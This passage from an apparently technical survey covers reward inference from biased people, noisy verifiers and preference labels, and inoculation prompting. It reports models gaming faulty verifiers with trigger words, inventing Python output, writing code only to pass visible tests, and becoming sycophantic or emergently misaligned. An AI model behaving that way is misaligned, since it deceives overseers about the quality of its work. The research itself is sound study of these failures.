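With enough data, every bias except prospect bias had at least one setting at which the learner did better than with a perfect planner. With 30 steps, the best setting was optimism at $\omega = 3.16$, followed by illusion of control at $n = 0.1$ and Boltzmann noise at $\beta = 10$. (At $n = 0.1$ the planner treats all possible outcomes as almost equally likely, which is the reverse of an illusion of control.) Many other settings, especially extreme ones, made the inference worse. The statistical comparison used each bias at its best setting,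 so it shows that a bias can help, but a typical degree of that bias may not.

The results were similar in a grid of slippery ice with holes and two rewards, where the effect is easier to see. A perfect planner made a detour around a hole to reach the larger reward, whether the smaller one was worth 1 or nothing. A planner that looked only five steps ahead took the smaller reward if it was worth anything, so its route showed whether that reward had value. Noise was also informative. A Boltzmann planner, which chooses actions with some randomness, behaved more consistently when both rewards were worth 4 than when both were worth 1, so its consistency indicated the size of the rewards.

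The third test was a driving simulation. A driver wanted to merge into a lane with two slower cars while keeping up speed, and the learner had to work out which of four weights the driver put on speed. With a planning horizon of seven steps, all four kinds of driver merged between the two cars, and the log loss was 1.383, close to the 1.386 of a random guess. With a horizon of three steps, drivers who cared enough about speed went off the road to overtake, and the loss fell to 0.690, about the same as if the learner had narrowed the four candidates down to two.

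### The theorem on mutual information

Chan and colleagues explain these results with mutual information. Let $\theta$ be the reward function and $d(\theta)$ the policy that a planner $d$ follows for it. The mutual information is

$$I(\theta; d(\theta)) = H(\theta) - H(\theta \mid d(\theta)),$$

where $H(\theta)$ is the learner's uncertainty about the reward at the start and $H(\theta \mid d(\theta))$ is the uncertainty left once it knows the policy. No method of inference can reduce the average log loss by more than this.

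A perfect planner's policy can contain no information about the reward when a Boltzmann-rational planner's policy contains all of it. The proof needs only one state and two actions. The first action earns a reward of $\theta$, a positive whole number, and the second earns nothing. A perfect planner always takes the first action, whatever $\theta$ is. A Boltzmann-rational planner takes it with probability $1/(1+e^{-\beta\theta})$, which is different for every $\theta$, so anyone who knows this probability can work out the reward exactly.

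In practice, a learner has to estimate the probability from a limited number of choices. With $\beta = 1$, the planner takes the first action 73 percent of the time if the reward is 1 and 88 percent if it is 2. If the true reward is 1, about 36 choices are typically enough to reach odds of 20 to 1 in favor of 1 over 2. For rewards of 5 and 6, the probabilities are 99.3 and 99.8 percent, and the learner needs more than 1,200 choices to reach the same odds. The theorem therefore shows what is possible with unlimited data, but strong preferences may still be hard to measure.

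### When the learner has the wrong model of the person

In the other half of the study, the simulated people kept their biases, but the learner assumed they were Boltzmann-rational, with $\beta = 10$. The learner inferred so poorly that it could have done better by ignoring the behavior and keeping its initial guess. Whether the learner had the wrong model of the person mattered far more than which bias the person had.

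Watching someone can leave a learner with a worse estimate of what they want than not watching. Suppose a nearby reward is worth 1 and a distant one 4, but the person plans only a few steps ahead and always takes the nearby one. The learner considers the truth and its reverse (nearby 4, distant 1) equally likely, and assumes Boltzmann rationality with $\beta = 1$. Under that assumption, the person would take the nearby reward 5 percent of the time if the truth holds and 95 percent of the time if the reverse does. After one observation, the learner's probability for the truth falls from 50 to about 5 percent, and its log loss rises from 0.69 to 3.05. A second observation lowers the probability to about 0.25 percent, so more data makes the learner more confident in the wrong answer.

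The clinicians who answer "90 percent" to the disease question pose the same problem. A learner that models errors only as random slips would infer that they wanted to report the test's sensitivity. A learner that models the common confusion between sensitivity and the chance of disease could infer that they were trying to give the chance of disease. Information about that confusion would have to come from another source, because a later impossibility result shows that behavior alone cannot separate a person's values from their errors.

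In the simulations, a roughly correct model of the person's bias was often good enough. When the learner assumed the right type of bias but the wrong strength, it still did better in many cases than when it assumed Boltzmann rationality. It also did better when it mistook one kind of short-sightedness for another, assuming a low discount factor $\gamma$ for a person who planned a fixed number of steps ahead, or the reverse.

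*On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) examines how accurate the learner's model of the person has to be. Its first theorem shows that when actions vary continuously, like the angle of a steering wheel, one can construct for any data set a person who behaves almost exactly as the learner assumes, but whose true reward is very far from the one the learner infers. However, this person has to deviate from the model at precisely the actions in the data set, which would be an extraordinary coincidence.

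Their second theorem rules out such cases with an assumption about how behavior depends on the reward. Roughly, if raising the value of something makes an action less likely, raising it further must never make that action more likely again. The expected error in the reward then has a limit:

$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert\tilde\theta - \theta^*\rVert^2 \;\leq\; \frac{2}{c}\;\mathbb{E}_s\Big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi^*(\cdot \mid s)\,\|\,\tilde\pi(\cdot \mid s)\big)\Big].$$

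Here $\theta^*$ and $\tilde\theta$ are the true and inferred reward parameters, $\pi^*$ is the person's real behavior, $\tilde\pi$ is the learner's model of it, and $c$ measures how strongly the assumption holds. Halving the error in the model halves the limit. Hong and colleagues found a simple navigation problem that breaks the assumption, but it held for many natural biases in their experiments. In grid worlds and a lunar landing game, including tests with human players, small errors in the model did not cause large errors in the inferred reward.

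This is compatible with the poor results in the earlier simulations. Someone who can see only a few steps ahead behaves very differently from a Boltzmann-rational person, and a large error in the model of the person allows a large error in the inferred reward.

A more cautious option is to give less weight to judgments that are probably biased. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* proposes lowering $\beta$ for such judgments instead of using one value for all of them. If one response's reward is 1 higher than the other's, lowering $\beta$ from 1 to 0.1 reduces the judge's assumed chance of preferring it from 73 to 52 percent. The judgment then has little effect on the learned reward. This limits the damage from a bias but loses information that an accurate model of the bias could recover.

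### Learning from deliberate failure

People can also make mistakes on purpose, to show what they don't want. Suppose the diner with $\beta = 1$ agrees to order badly, so that $-\beta$ replaces $\beta$ in the formula. Under the first set of values, the diner orders salad 66.5 percent of the time, soup 24.5 percent and curry 9 percent. Under the second set, the salad and soup figures are swapped. Each salad multiplies the odds of the first set by 2.7, the same factor as before, but 91 percent of orders now help to distinguish the two sets, compared with about a third before. Reaching odds of 20 to 1 therefore takes about seven meals instead of about 20. If the diner always picks the worst meal, one order is enough to identify the right set, whereas no number of orders would be enough if the diner always picked the best meal.

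The learner has to treat the failure as deliberate. If someone keeps ordering salad because it is the worst meal, a learner that takes the orders as sincere will count each one as evidence for the wrong values. Deliberate failures also give limited information, because knowing that salad is the worst meal does not show whether curry is better than soup, so good examples help too.

Shiarlis, Messias and Whiteson (2016), in *Inverse reinforcement learning from failure*, developed a method that uses both. They point out that failing on purpose is sometimes easier than succeeding. The learner matches the average features of the successes and moves away from those of the failures. In the survey's notation, it maximizes

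$$H(\pi) + \sum_k w_k z_k - \frac{\lambda}{2}\lVert w \rVert^2,$$

on the condition that the policy's average features equal those of the successes. $H(\pi)$ measures how random the policy is, $z_k$ is the policy's average for feature $k$ minus the failures' average, and $w_k$ is the weight of that feature in the part of the reward that comes from failures. The best weight is $w_k = z_k/\lambda$.

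Suppose a robot spends 20 percent of its time within a meter of a person under its current policy, and 60 percent in the failed demonstrations. Then $z_k = -0.4$. With $\lambda = 10$ the weight is −0.04, a slight penalty for being close to people, and with $\lambda = 1$ it is −0.4. A feature that has the same value in both, perhaps walking speed, gets no penalty. The method starts with a high $\lambda$ and lowers it gradually, so the robot learns first from the successes and then from the failures.

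The two requirements could make the failures redundant, because matching the successes exactly already fixes the policy's averages. *Human-Interactive Subgoal Supervision for Efficient Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Pan, Ohn-Bar and colleagues, 2018) avoids this by calculating the averages twice, once from the situations where the successes began and once from those where the failures began. The failures can then change what the robot does in situations that the successes don't cover.

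The method of Shiarlis and colleagues extends maximum causal entropy, the standard method, which uses only successes. On simulated and real robot data, the extended method learned faster and generalized better than the original, and its advantage was greatest when there were few successes. But it needs somebody to label each demonstration as a success or a failure, and it assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of features the designers already know.

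### Accidental failures and known limits on error

An accidental failure has a less certain relation to the intention. The person was trying to succeed, so most of what they did may have been right. *Donut as I do* (Grollman and Billard, 2011) presents a robot learner for this case, which observes people failing at a task and is designed to avoid repeating their mistakes. *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations* (2019), which introduced T-REX, reports that someone first had to sort the failures by hand into those that overshot the goal and those that fell short. This sorting related the failures to the intention, since the goal should lie somewhere between the two groups. A demonstrator who fails on purpose knows which fault they are showing and can tell the learner.

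Deliberate failures may still differ from the ones a robot will make. Tian, Wu and Bajcsy (2026), in *Position*, tested three reward models that score videos of robots against human rankings of the same videos. On picking up and placing objects, the models agreed with people on 72 to 77 percent of pairs. On tasks with tools, they agreed on only 52 to 62 percent, compared with 50 percent for guessing. The models tended to reward visible progress and overlook faults such as nuts spilling beside the plate. One of the three had trained on successful recordings altered to look like failures, but Tian and colleagues argue that such artificial failures leave out the mistakes that develop when a robot reacts to its own errors.

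They then added examples of real failures to the prompt of one reward model. Written descriptions of the failures hardly helped. Videos of them improved accuracy by about 8 percent on simple tasks, but not on the hardest ones. On the hardest tasks, accuracy improved, by about 10 percent, only when each video came with a score for every moment, chosen to agree with the human evaluators' preferences. The examples came from the same tasks as the test, so the benefit on unfamiliar tasks could be smaller. At least for subtle faults, the model seems to have needed both a recording of the behavior and information about when it became bad.

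A learner can also work with less precise information about the people it watches. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026), the learner knows only an upper limit on how far each demonstrator falls short of the best possible behavior. Suppose a commuter always takes the bus, and the learner knows that the bus is at most 1 point worse than their best option. It can then reject every reward function that makes the train 3 points better than the bus. Observing other commuters rules out more reward functions, leaving only those consistent with what the learner knows about every commuter.

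Kim and colleagues prove that this can recover the right set of reward functions even if none of the demonstrators is close to optimal, provided that their behavior is varied enough and some of the stated limits are nearly exact. They also construct cases in which maximum-entropy and ranking methods keep a fixed error while the possible error of their own method becomes arbitrarily small. Maximum-entropy methods tend to give a high reward to whatever demonstrators do often, even when it is a mistake. However, a reward function that values everything equally always satisfies the limits, because under it nobody makes any mistakes, so the learner needs a further rule for choosing among the reward functions that remain.

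## Whether the errors follow a pattern

Researchers who trust averaging to remove errors are often thinking of different errors from those who demand clean data. Random mistakes tend to cancel out over many examples, but if the mistakes follow a rule, more examples teach the model that rule more thoroughly. The most careful comparisons of the two cases come from reinforcement learning on tasks with exact answers, where experimenters can start with accurate scores and add any kind of error.

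### Errors that a model can learn to trigger

In May 2026, Egashira and colleagues trained two open models, Qwen3-1.7B and OLMo3-7B, on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. They used a close relative of GRPO with four attempts at each sum, and the models never saw the same sum twice. A verifier program marked the attempts against the exact answers, and the researchers added either random or systematic errors to its marks. One systematically faulty verifier rejected correct answers that used a common marker for displaying formulas. Another accepted wrong answers within 10 percent of the correct value, and two more accepted any answer containing a keyword, either "Certainly" or "python". The table shows each model's accuracy on 500 new sums.

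| Errors during training | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 20.6% | 16.2% |
| None | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Random: half of wrong attempts marked right | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Random: half of right attempts marked wrong | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Right answers with the formula marker marked wrong | 85.2% | 93.0% |
| Wrong answers within 10% of the truth marked right | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Any answer with "Certainly" marked right | 64.3% | 54.3% |
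| Any answer with "python" marked right | 0.6% | 2.0% |

Random errors and systematic false negatives mostly delayed learning. Systematic false positives did lasting damage, causing accuracy either to plateau too early or to collapse to almost zero. One result from random errors looks worse than a delay, since OLMo finished 13.5 points below the clean run when the verifier randomly rejected half of its right answers.

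A model can avoid systematic false negatives by writing its correct answers differently. In an extreme test, the verifier rejected every correct answer written in English. Qwen switched to Chinese, and OLMo added repetitive words that confused the language detector. Both then improved at arithmetic. A model can't do this if the verifier rejects every answer on some topic, because then nothing the model writes on that topic earns a reward.

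When a keyword is rewarded, using it is the easiest way to earn the reward. An attempt with the keyword always gets 1, while an ordinary attempt is right about a fifth of the time at the start and so averages about 0.2. Training therefore favors both keywords, but the resulting behavior differs. The models trained with "Certainly" opened with that word and then did mostly correct arithmetic. Once nearly every attempt contained it, all the marks in a group were equal and learning stopped. The models trained with "python" wrote Python code, which they could not run, and made up its output. For the sum above, one model answered −33.054 instead of 79.637.

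The verifier's initial error rate is a poor predictor of this. If the verifier's only mistake is to accept the 5 percent of wrong attempts that contain the keyword, Youden's J starts at 0.95, and the theory of random errors predicts hardly any delay. But as the keyword spreads to every attempt, the false positive rate rises to 100 percent and J falls to zero.

### Predicting a plateau or a collapse

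Egashira and colleagues looked for something they could measure before training that would predict the outcome. They settled on how often the trigger already appears in the model's answers and whether those answers tend to be right. For the second, they defined the conditional advantage of a trigger $t$ as

$$C(t) = \frac{1}{|S_t|}\sum_{y_i \in S_t} A^*(y_i),$$

where $S_t$ is the set of attempts that contain the trigger and $A^*(y_i)$ is the advantage that attempt $y_i$ would get from a perfect verifier. A positive value means that attempts with the trigger are better than average.

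They then trained OLMo about 60 times, each time with a verifier that accepted any answer containing a particular three-word phrase. Four of these runs show the pattern.

| Phrase | Share of answers at the start | Conditional advantage | Final share of correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| "to the result" | 12.1% | 0.27 | 68% |
| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 2% |
| "add the first" | 5.1% | 0.21 | 72% |
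| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 89% |

The first two phrases were about equally common, so their verifiers began with similar error rates, but one run plateaued and the other collapsed. "To the result" comes up naturally when a model explains an addition. "Reason step by" comes from the instructions in the prompt, and the model learned to repeat those instructions over and over instead of answering.

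"Let me verify" also tended to appear in wrong answers, but it was rarer, and the model stopped using it and learned to add. The average marks alone don't explain this, because the phrase always earned full marks. Perhaps the model got good at addition before it learned to use the phrase, and by then the phrase offered little extra reward.

A trigger that works only some of the time is less dangerous. When the verifier accepted "python" answers 80 percent of the time, training was very slow but no longer collapsed completely. At 50 percent, training went almost as well as with accurate marks. This may be because an invented answer then scores 0.5 on average, so doing the arithmetic scores higher once the model gets more than half of its sums right.

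Reducing the number of errors can even make the outcome worse. The verifier that accepted near-misses accepted them both above and below the true answer. A version that accepted them on only one side made fewer mistakes at first, but the models trained with it ended up less accurate, especially OLMo. Accepting errors on only one side probably teaches a model to guess too high or too low, because the true answer is no longer in the middle of the accepted answers.

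Using the perfect verifier on one step in ten turned most plateaus into delays, but preventing the "python" collapse required using it on every second step.

These results come from one kind of arithmetic problem and from errors the researchers invented. A 32-billion-parameter OLMo model showed the same three outcomes. But one faulty verifier did not harm a Qwen model already trained to follow instructions, because that model never wrote "python". Judging a verifier's errors therefore requires knowing what the model tends to write.

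### Wrong answers in the key

Verifiers also make mistakes when their answer key is wrong. Shao and colleagues reported in 2025 that this hardly mattered for Qwen2.5-Math-7B. When they trained the model with a key made up of its own wrong answers, its MATH-500 score came within 5 percent of its score with a correct key.

Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, found that many of these "wrong" answers were right. Some problems had several valid answers, but the original answer key listed only one. In other cases, the checking program failed to recognize a correct answer written in different notation. Zhu and Kang used GPT-5 Pro to list all the valid answers to each problem, compared the supposedly wrong answers with these lists, and removed 16.4 percent of the data. They then checked 100 of the remaining answers by hand, and all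 were wrong.

Training on this cleaned set of wrong answers gave scores 9.0 points lower on MATH-500 than training on correct answers, and 10.0 and 8.5 points lower on two groups of competition problems. The model did no better than one rewarded only for putting its answer in the required box. Even an answer key with 10 percent wrong answers lowered scores by 1.5 points on average. When half of the key was wrong, five newer training algorithms all scored at least 3.1 points lower than ordinary GRPO with a correct key.

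The effect of a wrong label depends on which wrong answer it contains, and a model's own typical mistakes make bad labels. Suppose a model answers the disease question from the first section eight times. It writes the correct "9 percent" three times, the common mistake "90 percent" three times, and two other numbers once each. A wrong label of "90 percent" would match three of the eight answers, while either of the other wrong numbers would match only one.

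| Answer in the key | Advantage of "9 percent" | Advantage of "90 percent" |
|---|---|---|
| 9 percent (correct) | 1.29 | −0.77 |
| 90 percent (typical mistake) | −0.77 | 1.29 |
| 37 percent (random number) | 0 | 0 |

When the answer key lists a mistake the model typically makes, training rewards that mistake. A random number matches none of the model's attempts, so they all get the same reward and the model learns nothing from that question. Scattered wrong answers in a mostly correct key should therefore act much like missing data. In Zhu and Kang's experiment, the model earned a 149 percent higher average reward with the wrong key than with the correct one, so it was matching its old mistakes easily. It also explored less, and when allowed several attempts at each test problem, it solved fewer problems than it had before training.

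A key containing only random answers pushed the model 6.7 to 27.8 points below its starting accuracy, which is worse than the result with the model's own mistakes. The rare rewards go to accidental matches, and there are no rewards for correct answers to counteract them. The model's own mistakes look like sensible answers to the question, so rewarding them may preserve more of its normal behavior. This result doesn't show what happens when random answers make up a small part of the key, which is the case that matters for the averaging argument.

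Zhu and Kang also studied real human mistakes. They took 600 examples from BIRD, a public collection of questions paired with database queries that people wrote to answer them. One researcher corrected each faulty query and another checked the correction, which changed 372 of the examples (62 percent). Five models with 32 to 685 billion parameters scored 5.7 to 12.1 points lower after training on the original queries than after training on the corrected ones. This is good evidence that cleaning such data is worthwhile. It is weaker evidence about whether the pattern of errors matters, because the two versions differ in the number of errors and there was no third version with the same number of scattered errors.

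### How "good enough" and "destructive" can both be right

Zhu and Kang called noisy data "destructive", and a month later Plesner and colleagues called an imperfect verifier "good enough". In an October 2026 survey of 58 studies, Gupta and Joshi conclude that the two papers disagree because one studied random flips and the other a model's own typical mistakes. Plesner and colleagues say that their results do not establish robustness to persistent biases.

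More broadly, the survey concludes that the harm depends less on how often a verifier errs than on whether the model can find and reproduce the error. Language models used as judges are a particular concern because they often accept wrong answers that have certain superficial features, which the model being trained can discover. In one study in the survey, judges that were at most 81 percent accurate made the model worse than before training, while judges that were at least 92 percent accurate improved it. If a judge with 81 percent accuracy had made random errors, equally often on right and wrong answers, J would have been 0.62 and the model should still have improved.

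Programs that check mathematical answers by fixed rules usually make the safer kind of error, rejecting right answers rather than accepting wrong ones. According to Gupta and Joshi, at least 99 percent of the answers they accept are right, but they reject between 7 and 14 percent of right answers, often because they don't recognize the notation. A model can learn to use notation that the program recognizes. This may be one reason reinforcement learning has worked well in mathematics despite flawed checkers.

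Even false positives that recur on every attempt are not always harmful. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) studied a public set of Python problems with about three tests each. Some wrong programs pass these tests every time. Zhang trained one group of models on these tests and another on about 105 tests per problem. The weak tests raised the training reward by 8.37 points. But on new problems, the models trained on them scored only 0.20 points lower, and a loss of more than 0.75 points was statistically unlikely. Results were similar for two other model families.

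About half of the false positives that Zhang inspected were real bugs, so the small effect doesn't mean that the programs were actually correct. The effect seems to have been small because the wrong programs had too little in common. Each problem's tests missed a different mistake, and no single trick worked on all of them. The untrained models already made the same mistakes, and the rate of false positives did not grow during training. The models had at most 1.5 billion parameters and short training runs, so a more capable model might still find a trick that works across problems.

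These results suggest that a persistent error does the most damage when many questions share it, the model already produces the error's trigger fairly often, and the trigger tends to come with wrong answers. But the evidence is narrow, because 44 of the 46 studies in the survey that trained a model used one from the Qwen family, and most of the tasks were mathematical.

### Preference labels that depend on length

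Preference data can have the same problem. Suppose the longer response is better in 60 of 100 pairs, and 20 of the 100 labels are wrong. If the errors are random, they flip about 12 of those 60 labels and 8 of the other 40, so the longer response still wins about 56 times. But if all 20 errors fall on pairs where the longer response was better, it wins only 40 times, and the data favor shorter responses.

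Cho, Kim and Kim (2026), in *Learning Where It Matters*, ran this comparison on a public set of dialogues with Pythia-2.8B, a small open model. They flipped labels either at random or in a way that favored shorter responses. The table shows how often the model ranked new pairs correctly after training with ordinary DPO or the more robust Dr. DPO.

| Labels flipped | DPO, random | DPO, by length | Dr. DPO, random | Dr. DPO, by length |
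|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 63.3% | 63.3% | 66.2% | 66.2% |
| 10% | 62.3% | 51.7% | 65.4% | 62.1% |
| 20% | 62.9% | 54.3% | 64.2% | 49.2% |
| 30% | 58.5% | 54.3% | 62.7% | 48.3% |
| 40% | 57.0% | 52.0% | 58.8% | 44.9% |

With ordinary DPO, flipping 10 percent of the labels by length did more damage than flipping 40 percent at random. Dr. DPO gave some protection at 10 percent but did worse than guessing from 20 percent on. This is probably because such methods discount labels that disagree with what the model has learned so far. Once the model has learned to prefer short responses, the methods discount the correct labels. The method Cho and colleagues propose held up better, scoring 58.3 percent with 20 percent of labels flipped by length, but this was well below its 64.9 percent with random flips. The DPO scores do not fall steadily as the flips increase, so small differences in the table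 may be due to chance.

Tying errors to response length is realistic, since *When Human Preferences Flip* notes that longer responses are harder for people to judge and may lead to more mistakes. Simulations in *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) instead made flips in the preference labels depend on an irrelevant feature of the responses. At a flip rate of 40 percent, none of the methods tested recovered the true direction of the preferences.

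But some patterns are less harmful than random errors. In *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Kethireddy and Das (2026) trained simulated robots on comparisons between short clips of movement. They kept the share of wrong labels fixed and changed which pairs received them. With 40 percent of the labels wrong, a two-legged walker scored 120 when the errors were random and 360 when they fell mainly on pairs of similar movements. Confusing two nearly identical clips does little harm because they deserve nearly the same reward.

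The opposite happened when the errors fell on pairs that the *learned* reward function rated about equal. A running robot then scored 2, compared with 309 for random errors at the same rate. A half-trained reward function can rate two clips about equal even when one is much better, and correct labels matter most for those pairs. Scores varied widely between runs, and the ranking of the error patterns changed from robot to robot.

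Li and colleagues also used a small vision-language model as the judge in a task where a cart has to balance a pole. The judge was wrong on 46 percent of pairs, barely better than chance. Training still worked fairly well, with a score of −201 (higher is better), whereas random errors at the same rate gave −2,237. Most of the judge's mistakes were on images that looked almost the same. A larger judge was wrong on only 7 percent of pairs, but its errors led to a worse score than random errors did (−158 against −22), although this comparison rests on a single run.

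### An experiment that could settle the question

The clearest results so far come from arithmetic, simulated robots and other tasks where a program can check the answer or compute the true reward. Trainers most need results for tasks without exact answers, such as medical advice or essays, because they have to rely on fallible judges for those.

A good test would start with a panel of experts' verdicts on a large set of such responses. Researchers would make several versions of the verdicts, corrupting, say, 20 percent in each, with the same numbers of false positives and false negatives. One version would have random errors. In others, the errors would favor long responses, confident wording or the model's own most common mistakes. Several families of models would train on every version for the same number of steps, and experts who had not seen the corrupted verdicts would judge the results.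 Similar quality across the versions would support the people who trust averaging, and trainers could choose a judge by its error rate. If the results varied as widely as they did for "Certainly" and "python", trainers would have to find out what a judge's mistakes have in common before using it.

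## Whether the model can be told which examples are bad

Trainers who know which examples are bad still have to convey that to the model. DPO does this by marking one response in each pair as worse, and reinforcement learning does it by giving bad responses lower rewards. Imitation has no built-in way to do it, so trainers can either drop a bad example or add words that mark it as bad. Textbooks often add such words, and a medical student who sees the wrong answer "90 percent" under the heading "common mistake" becomes less likely to write it.

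### Insecure code under a warning

Enkhbayar (2025), in *Learning from Negative Examples*, tested whether it helps to tell a language model which examples are bad. He fine-tuned copies of Llama-3.2-3B, a small open model, on different data sets, each mixed with clean code. One data set presented code with security holes as a correct solution. Another surrounded such code with warnings like "DO NOT USE" and explained what to avoid. Two more contained no insecure code, only prose descriptions of the holes or passing references to them in fiction and news. He then gave the trained models ordinary requests, such as writing a database query or a login function.

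| Training data | Outputs with insecure code | Outputs with a warning |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 16.7% | 0% |
| Insecure code presented as correct | 83.3% | 0% |
| Insecure code with warnings | 76.7% | 100% |
| Descriptions without code | 33.3% | 12% |
| Passing references | 23.3% | 0% |
| Secure code only | 10.0% | 0% |

The warnings had little effect on the code the model wrote, and it learned to write the warnings too. It put one on every output, although about a quarter of the outputs did not contain the insecure code. The model had apparently learned to treat the warning as part of the format of an answer, whether or not the code beneath it was insecure.

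Enkhbayar also examined the internal features of another small model, Gemma-2-2B. A feature linked to running code was about equally active whether the model wrote insecure code with a warning or without one, and much less active when it wrote secure code. He concludes that the model does not distinguish warning about a fault from committing it. This goes further than the evidence supports, because the model was writing insecure code in both cases, so a feature tied to such code should be active either way.

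Instructing the model to write secure code did not reduce its insecure output. Telling the model that its training might be compromised cut insecure output to zero, but trainers would only think to add that sentence if they already knew about the problem.

This is a small study by one author, on one kind of task, with models of at most 3 billion parameters. The reported percentages of insecure code suggest that each condition had only 30 outputs. If so, the warnings could have lowered the true rate by 20 percentage points without the test detecting it. Still, the warnings did not keep the rate anywhere near the model's original 16.7 percent.

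### What imitation does with a warning

The imitation loss explains why the model copied the warnings. Suppose a training example answers the disease question with "Wrong, do not copy: 90 percent". Let $x$ be the question, $w$ the warning and $b$ the bad answer. The loss on the whole response splits into two parts:

$$-\log \pi_\theta(w, b \mid x) = -\log \pi_\theta(w \mid x) - \log \pi_\theta(b \mid x, w).$$

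The first part trains the model to reply to the plain question with a warning, and the second trains it to follow the warning with the bad answer, so a user who asks the plain question gets both.

If the trainers move the warning into the prompt, only the second part remains. The model still learns to answer "90 percent" after the warning, but it is not trained to write the warning. Its answer to the plain question depends on how far the training generalizes to prompts without the warning. Trainers can also teach the intended behavior directly by adding good answers $g$ to plain questions, which contribute a term $-\log \pi_\theta(g \mid x)$.

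The laundry-folding robot described earlier had this arrangement, with labels for good and poor actions in its input.

One compromise is to leave the mistake in the response but exclude it from the loss, so that the model reads the mistake without learning to write it. *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models* (2025) tests this on multiplication and sudoku, using three models with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters. The researchers inserted errors into worked solutions and trained the models only on the steps that recognized and corrected them. The models did not learn to correct themselves.

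### Asking for the bad behavior

Inoculation prompting marks bad examples by adding a request for the bad behavior to their training prompts. The trainers leave the responses as they are and drop the request when people use the model. Two teams (Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues; Tan, Woodruff and colleagues) had been testing this idea and settled on a common name for it. Each published a paper called *Inoculation Prompting* in October 2025.

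Wichers and colleagues tried it on four data sets that taught a useful skill together with a fault.

| Task | Fault in the data | Request added in training | Result without the request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Python problems | Code written only to pass the visible test | Make the code work on that test alone | More correct solutions, less cheating |
| Scoring restaurant reviews | Reviews that mention ambiance always score high | Score those reviews higher | Most of the lost accuracy regained |
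| Greatest common divisors | The user is always right and gets praise | Behave as if the user's solution is correct | Less agreement with wrong solutions, slightly lower accuracy |
| Replies to Reddit posts | Persuasive but abusive replies | Write a mean and disrespectful reply | Less abuse, slightly more persuasive |

In the Python experiment, every training solution was a cheat, yet with two of the four requests tried, the model solved more problems than before training. Wichers and colleagues suggest that the model still learned to follow instructions and write valid code, which fits the view that models pick up the form of an example. Unrelated instructions, such as one not to write in C#, worked much worse.

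The wording matters greatly. In the divisor task, changing "Behave as if the above solution is correct" to "Respond as if" removed much of the benefit. The task's measure of success was also lenient, because a model can stop agreeing with a wrong solution without giving the right one. *Why Inoculation Prompting Fails on Sycophancy* rebuilt the task to rule out shortcuts and found that the method rarely leads a model to correct the user.

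Tan and colleagues started with a toy case. They rewrote the answers to school mathematics problems in Spanish, all in capital letters, then trained GPT-4.1 on them with the instruction "You always speak in Spanish". When the instruction was removed after training, the model answered other questions in English, often still in capitals. When the training instruction asked for capitals instead, the model wrote Spanish with normal capitalization.

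Adding "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to the training prompts greatly reduced emergent misalignment in models trained on insecure code, cheating on tests or unpopular tastes in art. The models trained on insecure code still wrote it, though. The added sentence covered the malice that the code seemed to imply but not the insecure coding itself, so trainers who want to prevent both may have to request both in the training prompts.

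Later results are similar. *Inoculation Prompting Composes With Alignment Pretraining* reports that a strong request cut emergent misalignment from about 7 percent to 0.2–0.3 percent in three 6.9-billion-parameter models. Anthropic has used inoculation prompting in reinforcement learning for its own models. *Inoculation Adapters* (Riché, Tan and colleagues, 2026) reports that this reduced the emergent misalignment caused by cheating during that training by 75 to 90 percent.

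### Why a request limits the damage

Tan and colleagues propose that when the prompt requests the bad behavior, the request accounts for that behavior and the model has less to learn. As a simplified example, suppose the model gives the bad response with probability $p = 1/(1+e^{-z})$, where $z$ is a score that training can raise. The slope of the loss $-\log p$ with respect to $z$ is $-(1-p)$, so each example pushes the score up in proportion to $1-p$. If a model answers an English question in Spanish 1 percent of the time, the push is 0.99. If a request for Spanish has already raised that rate to 95 percent, the push is 0.05, about a twentieth as strong, and less of it can spread to other prompts.

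This explanation predicts that requests that produce more of the bad behavior before training should protect better. Wichers and colleagues found correlations of 0.57 to 0.90 between how much bad behavior a request produced before training and how well it protected, in four comparisons. In a fifth, choosing requests this way failed because the untrained model ignored instructions and no request made it cheat.

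The model must also associate the request with the behavior. After Tan and colleagues taught a model that "Bob" speaks Spanish, "You are Bob" worked almost as well as a direct request for Spanish. A similar association between "Alice" and capital letters worked less well.

O'Brien, Young and colleagues (September 2026) scaled this up in *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms*, and their work is also relevant to warnings. They trained a 120-billion-parameter model on about 300 million tokens (word pieces) of documents in which AI systems misbehave in a special "quarantine" mode. In a typical document, an AI plays down the symptoms of a possible heart attack, and a researcher's note explains that the answer is dangerous and that the AI would normally send the patient to emergency care. They then fine-tuned the model on risky advice with a prompt that put it in quarantine mode. Outside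 that mode, it gave risky advice 21 percent of the time, compared with 49 percent for a model that had not seen the documents. A model that got the same prompt without the documents showed no such improvement.

A large model can learn something from commentary on bad behavior, even when the commentary is part of the text it is trained on. But the approach did not work reliably for models with 30 billion and 550 billion parameters. An ordinary request for harmful advice reduced risky advice further.

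A less favorable explanation is that the model ties what it learns to any fixed sentence in the training prompts, whatever the sentence says. In *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results*, Riché and Warncke (2026) repeated several of the earlier experiments with irrelevant sentences, such as a fact about the planet Venus. Some of these also suppressed traits. With one bad-advice dataset, training under one standard system prompt and testing under another was enough to lower emergent misalignment. However, the irrelevant sentences did not suppress Spanish or capitals, and each condition was run only once. Riché and Warncke conclude that part of the published effect comes from the change of prompt, but they cannot say how much.

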